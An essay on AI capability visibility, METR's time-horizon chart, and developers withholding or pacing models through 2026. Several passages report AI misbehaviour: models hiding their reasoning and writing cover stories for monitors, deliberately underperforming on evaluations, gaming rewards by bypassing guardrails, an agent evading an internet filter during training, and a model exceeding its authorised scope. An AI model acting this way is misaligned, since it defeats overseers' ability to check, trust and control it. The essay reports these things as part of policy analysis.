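The ability to recognise a test is dangerous mainly because a model can use it to hide its other dangerous abilities. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes concealed their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. METR (2026) warns that capable models may also hold back on evaluations. A model that deliberately does badly on a hacking test will look safe to the people checking it.

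Research automation happens on a company's own computers, so outsiders depend on what the company tells them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic also surveyed its own staff, but METR (2026) reviewed the results and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

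So far the evidence on research automation is fairly reassuring. In September 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Fable 5.1, remained well below its human researchers and was speeding up their work in line with existing trends. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Research automation still counts as dangerous because a company whose models improve their successors could move from safe systems to unsafe ones faster than anyone can check.

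The remaining group of abilities is harmless and gets little public attention. These abilities, such as finding one clause in a thousand-page contract, matter mostly to people who use AI at work.

### When alarm and money follow the wrong signal

Someone who judges AI by trying it will mostly see the abilities the table lists as visible and harmless. They may worry too much about a chatbot and too little about a model with extensive knowledge of virology. Investors can make a similar mistake by funding whatever impresses customers. On this argument, society learns almost nothing from a sensational launch about how close the real dangers are, and the alarm and spending that follow are misdirected.

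In TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Becoming Invisible* (2025), Garrison Lovely argued that AI had kept improving in ways ordinary users did not notice, which could leave society "dangerously unprepared". He wrote that the public had seen a big jump between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and might never see one that size again, even if progress continued.

Paul Christiano made a related point in 2023, when he defended his work on training models with human ratings. He wrote that this training did not appear to increase the capabilities directly relevant to risk, and that it affected risk only indirectly, by making AI more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions does not add to its knowledge of biology. He compared delaying AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes would stay painful and unpopular.

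His remark fits ChatGPT, whose test scores barely differed from its predecessors', better than it fits later training. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to improve models' mathematics and programming, and Mills describes it as one of the techniques behind the rapid recent gains. She adds that capable models become better at "gaming" their rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. Any dangerous knowledge a model has is also easier to use when the model follows instructions exactly.

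### Does it matter which ability impresses people?

The usual reply is that money raised because of a harmless capability can also fund dangerous ones. Suppose an image generator becomes popular and its maker raises $10 billion. The company spends much of the money on chips and trains a larger general model on them. That model draws better pictures, but it also writes better code and answers harder questions about chemistry.

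The reply depends on abilities rising together, and they largely do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests, in subjects ranging from common sense to medicine and school mathematics. A single combined score, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, captured 70.8% of it. If the tests had been unrelated, the best combined score would have captured about 8%, or slightly more by chance.

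More recent models show the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores published in July 2026 for 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 tests, including tests of paid professional work. One combined score captured 79.4% of the variation, and every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. These are nearly the same finding, because if all 12 tests correlated at 0.79, a combined score would capture about 81% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one combined score captured 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests.

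Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI, which found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, cautions that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost anything. When Zhu removed whatever a model's release date could predict, the main factor's share of what the tests had in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%.

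This caveat is less damaging to the indirect argument than it seems, because that argument depends on abilities improving over the same period as money and computing power increase, not on a single ability underlying all the others. The pattern across release dates is evidence that they do improve in this way. Ren and colleagues also compared the results of 21 chat models with the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power did better on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous chatbots, with a correlation of 0.62. So the models the public prefers also tend to have cost more to train.

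The correlations leave room for specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds, beside the general pattern, a much smaller one in which some models are good at long tasks involving tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. Zhu predicted scores on a test slightly better from several factors than from one, but only with some statistical methods. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that one factor explains 90% of the variation on five tests, yet scores on coding and difficult knowledge questions are nearly uncorrelated.

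If that last result holds for current models, money spent on the best-selling product, which is increasingly programming, would not increase every danger equally. Programming skill helps a model break into software and automate AI research. Detailed scientific knowledge helps more with biological weapons, and models could gain that knowledge more slowly.

The tests in these studies also measure ordinary abilities. None scored models on designing a pathogen, so the claim that dangerous abilities rise with the rest is an extrapolation. Mythos Preview gives the claim some support. Officials worried about the model's hacking, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a striking leap on many tests at once, as one would expect if hacking improved as part of a general advance.

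### Money for customers and money for research

Investment can raise general ability only if some of it reaches research and training. A popular product also needs salespeople, advertising and chips to answer customers' questions, which do little to make the next model more capable. Habryka allows for this in his guess that a dollar spent on applications counts for only a tenth as much as one spent on AGI research.

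His guess limits the reply but doesn't defeat it. Suppose a successful chatbot attracts $100 million, of which $10 million goes to AGI research and $90 million to applications. The $90 million then shortens timelines as much as $9 million of research money would, so the full $100 million has the effect of $19 million spent on research. Research gets a tenth of the money but accounts for slightly more than half of the effect. The effect on timelines therefore depends partly on the share that reaches research, which investment totals don't show.

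The two kinds of spending also affect each other. Customers' payments can fund the next training run, and a company can train models in data centres it built for customers when demand allows. But while a company is short of chips, its researchers can't use the ones that are serving customers. A very popular product could therefore briefly slow a developer's research, although it would also help the company raise money for more chips.

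### What developers had before the public saw it

Even someone who knew which abilities to watch would usually see them late, because developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period of internal use normally lasts weeks or months, while the company tests and adjusts the model. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before it was announced. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when ChatGPT, which used a weaker model, astonished the public.

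Some models may never be released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been over its predecessor, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. By late November, more than two dozen sources had told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

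"Far more powerful" is a stronger claim than anything Anthropic published in August. The models may have improved a lot in three months, or worried employees may have described them more dramatically than a company report would. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't test the models.

The gap can also exist within a single release. Anthropic's June model had a public version, Fable 5, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. When Fable 5 detects a hacking request, it passes the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. The public therefore sees hacking skill at about Opus 4.8's level, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as writing attacks.

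Companies may keep more capabilities hidden once models can do AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Keeping a model internal would speed up the company's own work and prevent rivals from copying the model by training on its answers. One interviewee expected companies to sell smaller models trained on the answers of a larger one that they never release. Others pointed to factors that work against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks and a culture of boasting.

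The gap between internal use and public announcement delays outsiders' reaction by the same length of time. Trump signed his voluntary testing order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and at least fourteen weeks after Anthropic's staff could use the model. Before the announcement, only the company and those it chose to inform could prepare. Models can also do harm before they are released. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

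Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice all require developers to report on the risks of using their own systems internally, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. An agency that doesn't know about a model can't demand information about it, and a company may avoid some duties by describing a working system as research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers regularly disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

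Outside inspection is possible, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed by letting METR test their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participation was voluntary, and any of the four could have withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part.

Secrecy leaves some people more ignorant than others. In April 2025, AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* set off an online debate about who would learn of a breakthrough. One participant expected China's government to find out even if the American public didn't, much as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb project while most of Congress did not. Another thought that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, but that without credible sources, everyone else could dismiss it as hype.

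If they are right, the gap weakens the helpful effects of visibility more than the harmful ones. An investor can act on a rumour, but a senator who wants to regulate a model needs evidence that colleagues will accept. The reaction to Mills's article fits this only in part, because lawmakers responded to a leak about models they had never seen. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year. Lawmakers can evidently react to a well-sourced report, but they depend on employees who are willing to talk.

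### Has 2026 changed the pattern?

In hacking, alarm is now a response to a real danger. Governments and banks reacted to Mythos before the public could use it. In late September Google at first limited Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts, although it also advertised the model's skill at software engineering and at legal and financial work.

Hacking is easier to demonstrate than the other dangerous abilities. A researcher can run an attack on their own computer, where it either works or fails, and the software's maker can then fix the flaw. Epoch AI's Firefox test didn't depend on any developer's account of its own model, and other specialists can check the result because GLM 5.3 is free to download. Nobody can prove in the same harmless way that a model helps people make a pathogen. The evidence about research automation stays inside the companies, and if a model can recognise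 tests, the evidence about its other abilities is less reliable.

Attention to hacking could leave other dangers less noticed. Trump's June order selects models for early government review by their hacking ability, so a model that was exceptional at biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. While abilities rise together, such a model is unlikely, and a hacking score is a reasonable stand-in for general capability. But if coding ability and scientific knowledge stop rising together, as Krakauer's result suggests they can, the government could miss such a model.

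## Does publishing capability tests feed the race?

Independent tests can show governments and the public what AI systems can do before they cause harm. Investors and rival developers read the same results, so publishing them could also speed up the race. In 2023, most of the safety researchers who answered a funder's survey thought the benefits of measuring AI's abilities outweighed this risk. A chart that METR has published since 2025 is a test case for that view. Investors and forecasters have used it heavily, but there is little sign that lawmakers have.

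### Why testers hesitated

A test result can show companies what AI is good for. If a model can fix a software fault that takes an engineer an hour, a software company learns what to buy and an investor learns what to fund. Results also show developers where their models fail. To find a model's limits, testers have to get the best performance out of it, so a full report may describe prompts and supporting software that others can copy.

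The Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4 faced this problem in the summer of 2023, when it published results for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude without the transcripts or details of the agents it had built. One commenter still worried that developers would compete for the highest score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. The team answered that it had reported how many agents completed each task, which made it similarly hard to compare models.

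### Christiano's argument for publishing

Paul Christiano, who ran the centre, thought the team should eventually share much more. He expected most of the risk over the next few years to come from AI surprising people. A developer that underestimates its model may spend too little on security, or wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Clear public evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend. He believed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

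He accepted that the same information would attract investment, but gave several reasons to expect a smaller effect there:

- Unless AI caused a major accident, he expected information about its abilities to matter more to policy than to investment. Investment also depends on chips, trained staff and paying customers.
- People who build language models already have a good feel for what they can do, so written results mostly inform outsiders.
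- The people keenest to scale up AI were already short of chips, money and trained researchers. Making more people enthusiastic would therefore add less and less speed, while policy seemed to respond strongly to clarity and consensus.

He also thought that slower progress later would offset part of any speed-up, and that testers were unlikely to give away a decisive idea. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently found that it answered better when it reasoned step by step.

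Christiano's "wild guess" was that sharing the information does 5 to 10 times as much good as the acceleration does harm. If publishing reduced the risk by 20%, for example, the acceleration would add back only 2–4%. He had no data behind the ratio, but he would have to be overestimating it by a factor of more than five for publishing to do net harm.

Christiano's argument about agents now looks weaker than the rest of his case. He was especially unworried about sharing information on agents because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, since people can read and check each step an agent takes. Oliver Habryka expected developers to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks instead, which would make them harder to check. In January 2026, Sequoia's *2026*, an essay by a venture-capital firm, credited the progress of agents both to reinforcement learning and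 to software built around the models, so each man was partly right. Habryka still favoured sharing information about capabilities, and the rest of Christiano's case doesn't depend on agents being safe.

### What 30 safety researchers thought

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what language-model systems could do in the real world. She told the people she consulted that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought it was still worth doing because it could convince people that superhuman AI was close, if it was, and support precautions that took effect when models reached certain abilities.

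Her survey was meant to guard against the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten funders could each launch a project, and nine think it would do harm. If the tenth disagrees and launches it, the project goes ahead, even though the tenth is the one most likely to have misjudged it. Anyone who can act alone therefore has a reason to ask what the others think.

In September 2023 Cotra sent the survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Thirty replied. Eleven thought the funding would be positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less settled, as 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn.

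Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. A bigger limitation is that Cotra, who wanted to launch the project, picked the people herself. She tried to include people from universities and AI companies, policy specialists and the most pessimistic researchers, but someone else might have chosen a different mix. She also asked them to ignore what else the money and effort could achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the most favourable answer, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

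Habryka leaned toward support as long as the money paid for small experiments rather than, say, a $5 million run to train a model on a large variety of games. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests for dangerous abilities than about tests of general usefulness, which are closer to what developers are trying to improve.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four who had no idea, raised the most serious objection. He agreed that people probably need to see what AI can do, but knew of no workable plan for what to do once tests revealed dangerous abilities. He expected developers to train their models until the warning signs disappeared, press on regardless, or realise the danger and switch to a completely different approach. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on AI's capabilities straight away. He also feared that the tests would give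 a false sense of security.

Safety frameworks were an attempt to supply the missing plan, because they tie a developer's precautions to its test results. Anthropic later withdrew its unconditional promise to pause once keeping it became burdensome, which supports Soares's objection. His objection is strongest against relying on tests alone. But without any tests, a government that wanted to act would find it harder to know when.

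### What METR's chart measures

The team at the Alignment Research Center became METR, which introduced its best-known measurement, the time horizon, in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes about half the time. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method. METR times human experts on programming and AI research tasks lasting from seconds to hours, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

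METR at first found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) then reported a roughly sixfold increase in the nine months after the original paper, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The same article, by one of the paper's main authors, warned that many people overstate the precision of the results. It also corrected the common misreading that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours.

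### Who has used it

The venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR's measurements as evidence. Assuming a doubling every seven months, it predicted that agents would reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. It told company founders to plan accordingly. Sequoia started from about 30 minutes of reliable work, so a full day was four doublings away. At the faster rate METR has measured more recently, that would take about 14 months.

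*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a critical essay by someone who built one of METR's test tasks, concludes that the chart has probably increased venture funding, because investors tend to follow one another. *How to game the METR plot* also suspects that the chart influenced significant investments, but its author admits never having been in the boardrooms. Sequoia's essay shows that investors used the chart to argue for a bet, but not that they would have invested less without it. By 2026, the companies' revenue was already a strong argument for investing.

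The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the chart of those scores rising. This probably overstates the chart's importance, since the same computers also serve paying customers and developers have their own tests.

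A METR researcher, speaking personally, suggested three signs that would appear if METR's time-horizon chart mainly drove companies to build AI that improves itself: companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked company plans would set targets for it. The researcher thought none of this was happening. Someone at one of the developers added that the company cared about long tasks, but for reasons unrelated to METR's test. Neither was a neutral observer, but outsiders could at least look for the researcher's three signs.

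The chart has most clearly influenced forecasts. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk, Ududec (2025) of Britain's AI Security Institute says many predictions of when powerful AI will arrive rely on METR's data. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* used the chart to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but the post predicted 24 in case growth had sped up. Benjamin Todd calls the trend's future perhaps the most important question in AI forecasting. He expects the trend to continue until 2028 because he thinks investment in computing and research will continue, and some of those investors cite the trend as their reason to invest.

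There seems to be no prominent example of a legislator citing the chart. The closest case is METR's own advice to the US government in March 2025, when officials were preparing the plan for winning the AI race. METR told them that time horizons had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, and that AI could handle month-long tasks within another five. It also warned that AI's improving skill at AI research could create a "very destabilizing" feedback loop. The plan still put faster innovation first. The chart also reached the government indirectly. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, it was the main basis for the timelines in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast whose readers included the US vice-president.

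### A warning or an advertisement?

Journalists have presented METR's chart as both exciting and worrying. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says it provoked "excitement and unease". In the New York Times article, METR's researchers put the chance that AI would begin rapidly improving itself in 2026 at anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The Atlantic used the chart as evidence that the AI boom was not a bubble, which is reassuring to investors.

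*Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that general measurements like this one help AI companies and their investors more than they help the public, and so probably raise the risk. The essay compares the chart with Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Gordon Moore later called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies were afraid of falling behind and invested enough to keep up with it. One reader objected that AI's progress follows scaling laws, which don't depend on what people want. But people still decide how much computing power to buy.

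METR's researcher gave much the same defence as Christiano, that the companies already believe AI could soon improve itself but the public doesn't. To discourage competition over scores, METR doesn't colour the chart by company or publish a ranking, and it keeps many of its tasks private. It also publishes results that dampen enthusiasm. In 2025, its randomised trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed they were about 20% faster. Sceptics took this as proof that the boom in AI programming was mostly hype. METR has since estimated that the tools now probably speed programmers up by about 20%.

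A warning also has to be accurate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Alarm spread online after METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Marcus considered the alarm unjustified in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR said that month that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The chart was therefore least reliable for the most capable models, where a warning would matter most.

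So far the chart has probably done more to advertise AI than to prompt regulation. That counts against Christiano's expectation that information about capabilities would affect policy more than investment. But officials responded within days to Anthropic's findings about Mythos's hacking skills, whereas no particular agency can tell from a five-hour time horizon what it should do. Uesato's greater confidence in tests for dangerous abilities therefore seems justified, although the Mythos findings came from the developer rather than an independent tester.

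*Measuring is not enough anymore* also favors tests that point to changes in how companies build AI, such as tests of how easily people can monitor what a model is doing. Reporting general results only to governments and rival developers might still help rivals pace themselves, but the public, whom METR most wants to inform, would not see them.

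## Can developers avoid setting off a race by holding models back?

If impressive products start races, a developer might avoid one by not releasing its best model. Developers have held back or restricted models at least six times since 2019, usually because they feared misuse or didn't trust the model to behave. Avoiding a race was the main reason a developer gave only once, when Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic finished Claude, and the race started anyway.

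### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could convincingly continue a passage of text. It published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

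By then others had caught up, partly because OpenAI had described how it built the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The same month Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large.

OpenAI held GPT-2 back to prevent misuse, so the copies aren't evidence of a failed attempt to stop a race. But newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and many people heard of GPT-2 only because of those reports. A developer that wants to avoid excitement has to withhold a model and also keep quiet about it.

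### Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it was a start-up of about 50 people. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune, but chose to continue testing the chatbot internally to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4.

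Perrigo estimates that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him in 2024 that he suspected waiting had been the right decision, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He compared his position to a prisoner's dilemma, because the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back.

The delay probably gave the world little extra time. If Anthropic had launched Claude at the end of August, the excitement might have begun three months earlier. Christiano and Habryka put the effect of ChatGPT's launch, compared with no launch at all, at between one and sixteen weeks. Moving the same excitement by three months would matter less than that. Anthropic, then a little-known start-up, might also have caused a smaller sensation than OpenAI did.

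Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, which gave Amodei more credibility than Sam Altman when both warned lawmakers about advanced AI. If Anthropic had launched first, it would have had more money in 2023 but a weaker reputation for caution.

### Did word of Claude hasten ChatGPT?

Some people believe that Anthropic's restraint backfired because OpenAI hurried to launch a chatbot in response to one that Anthropic was deliberately keeping off the market. The journalist Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI. In November 2022 OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks, using a model the company already had.

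Hao's account relies on unnamed current and former OpenAI employees. It fits the separate report that OpenAI launched ChatGPT mainly to keep other companies from upstaging it. But that report doesn't single out Anthropic, and no memo or recording like those that documented Google's alarm seems to have come out. OpenAI also had other reasons to launch, since John Schulman's team had already tuned a model for conversation and the company wanted the public to find the model's faults.

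The rumours more plausibly affected when OpenAI launched than whether it did. OpenAI would probably have offered a chatbot within months, since GPT-4 was nearly ready. Still, if Hao is right, Anthropic held Claude back and hurried OpenAI anyway, because OpenAI knew enough about Claude to fear it but didn't know that Anthropic had decided to wait. Rivals react to what they expect a company to release, so holding a model back doesn't reassure them unless they know it will stay unreleased.

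### GPT-4 and the hired forecasters

OpenAI was holding back a stronger model of its own at the time. It had been refining GPT-4 and its launch plans since early August 2022. It spent six months on safety work, partly because of acceleration risk.

To learn how launching GPT-4 might affect the race, OpenAI hired forecasters who had done well in forecasting competitions. They predicted how changing the timing, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

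OpenAI called its methods experimental and published no figures from the exercise, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month delay to slow the field by days or by months. OpenAI didn't wait another six months. It also had reason to doubt that quieter publicity would help much, because recent launches had taught it that a quiet announcement has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. It was almost certainly thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced with little fanfare as a "research preview".

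There was also less of a race left to prevent by the time GPT-4 launched in March 2023. OpenAI had spent months preparing the model, partly to avoid a race, but during those months it launched ChatGPT, which started one. Google then announced Bard, and in February Microsoft released a new Bing to the public, which it confirmed on the day of GPT-4's launch had been running a version of the model.

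It's also unclear how much of the preparation was a real delay. *GPT-4's release was delayed by ~8 months*, a short online post, suggests that OpenAI probably needed the time to make the model useful. It offers a guess that tuning a model on people's ratings might always take about a fifth of its development time. An early tuned version of GPT-4 was significantly worse on most measures than the one OpenAI released. If OpenAI would have spent the months improving GPT-4 anyway, it gave up little by waiting.

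### Did Anthropic promise not to lead?

In March 2023 Anthropic explained that it had first used Claude for safety research and began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. It also said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Many readers concluded that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward.

A year later Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as the most capable public system at the time by some measures. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise, and some said its leaders had privately told people they wouldn't advance the frontier. No such written promise has surfaced, and the 2023 statement described only a decision about one model and a general wish. The private conversations can't be checked, but Anthropic seems to have let people believe it had made this commitment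 while that helped it recruit and raise money from people who worried about AI.

Amodei has since defended being in the lead as part of his "race to the top" on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

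In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the exchange is worth it. He argues that Anthropic's approach pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and that even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. He also points out that Amodei says a company can set an example from second place, though Amodei thinks the effect is weaker. If most of the influence survives in second place, Anthropic could have followed its apparent 2023 policy and lost only a modest amount of influence, though perhaps a lot of revenue.

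### The restricted models of 2026

The table sets these early cases beside the main ones of 2026.

| Model | What the developer held back | Main reason it gave | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model, for nine months | Misuse | Built equivalents within six months |
| Claude, 2022–23 | The whole model, for at least six months | Avoiding a race | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
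| GPT-4, 2022–23 | The whole model, for about seven months | Safety work, and partly acceleration risk | Google hurried, but because of ChatGPT |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General access, from February to June | Skill at hacking | OpenAI reached a similar danger level by September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Advanced hacking abilities | Skill at hacking | Google at first restricted its next model too |
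| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The planned October release | Unreliable behaviour | Anthropic released new models in November |

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches. Meanwhile, Anthropic let selected companies use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

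OpenAI said on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety framework. According to Axios, it limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Other customers began receiving a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

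None of the three 2026 decisions was mainly an attempt to avoid a race. A company that restricts a model to prevent hacking succeeds if banks and software makers can repair their systems before criminals get the same ability. Its rivals don't need to slow down, as long as they take long enough to catch up. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Luisa Rodriguez expects Chinese developers to match any worrying abilities of the best American AI about six months later. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted in June that China would match Mythos by the end of the year. By that estimate, restricting Mythos gave defenders several useful months.

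Withholding a model prevents a race only if it changes how rivals behave, and announcing the model can defeat that purpose. In April, Anthropic announced what Mythos could do without releasing it to the public, so competitors and governments learned that such a model was possible. This helped with preparation, since officials responded within days, but it removed much of the secrecy that might have kept rivals from racing. There is no good evidence that the announcement made OpenAI or Z.ai work faster than they already were.

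### From holding back releases to slowing development

In 2026 the leading companies also began to slow some of their training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only with better safeguards.

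Accidents and safety gaps prompted these pauses. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed slowing down as a general policy. AI company employees had published an open letter in July under the name "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei adopted their phrase for his goal.

His first reason was that AI was now speeding up its own development and had been advancing much faster since about the summer. His second was a fear that more capable agents would repeat the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months a swarm of them might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

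His plan has three parts, which companies and governments could carry out in any order. Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Governments would help them do this, because some of the coordination might otherwise be illegal. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as compliance could be checked. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators.

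Amodei said that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them directly. He thought even one or two extra years now would greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted companies to spend the time operating carefully, aligning models with human intentions, understanding their inner workings and testing them.

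Christiano made much the same argument in 2023, guessing that a day gained late was worth at least twice a day gained early. If he and Amodei are right, 2022 was a poor time for Anthropic to hold Claude back for months, because researchers could learn little about dangerous systems from the Claude of that time. Amodei's argument is also convenient for a company that spent the intervening years building a lead, although that doesn't make it wrong.

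Rival chief executives Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States couldn't have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China.

### The proposals of 30 November

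On 30 November 2026, both leading companies published new plans. Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He still thought a complete pause was neither possible nor desirable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that, under Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

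Anthropic itself took some smaller steps, including delaying the start of pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are so close to one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He said the delay didn't follow any specific incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

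Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it. If a company finishes such a model every four months, 14 days is about 12% of the cycle, while the proposed 60 to 90 days would be half to three quarters of it. Research would slow by less than those shares, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts.

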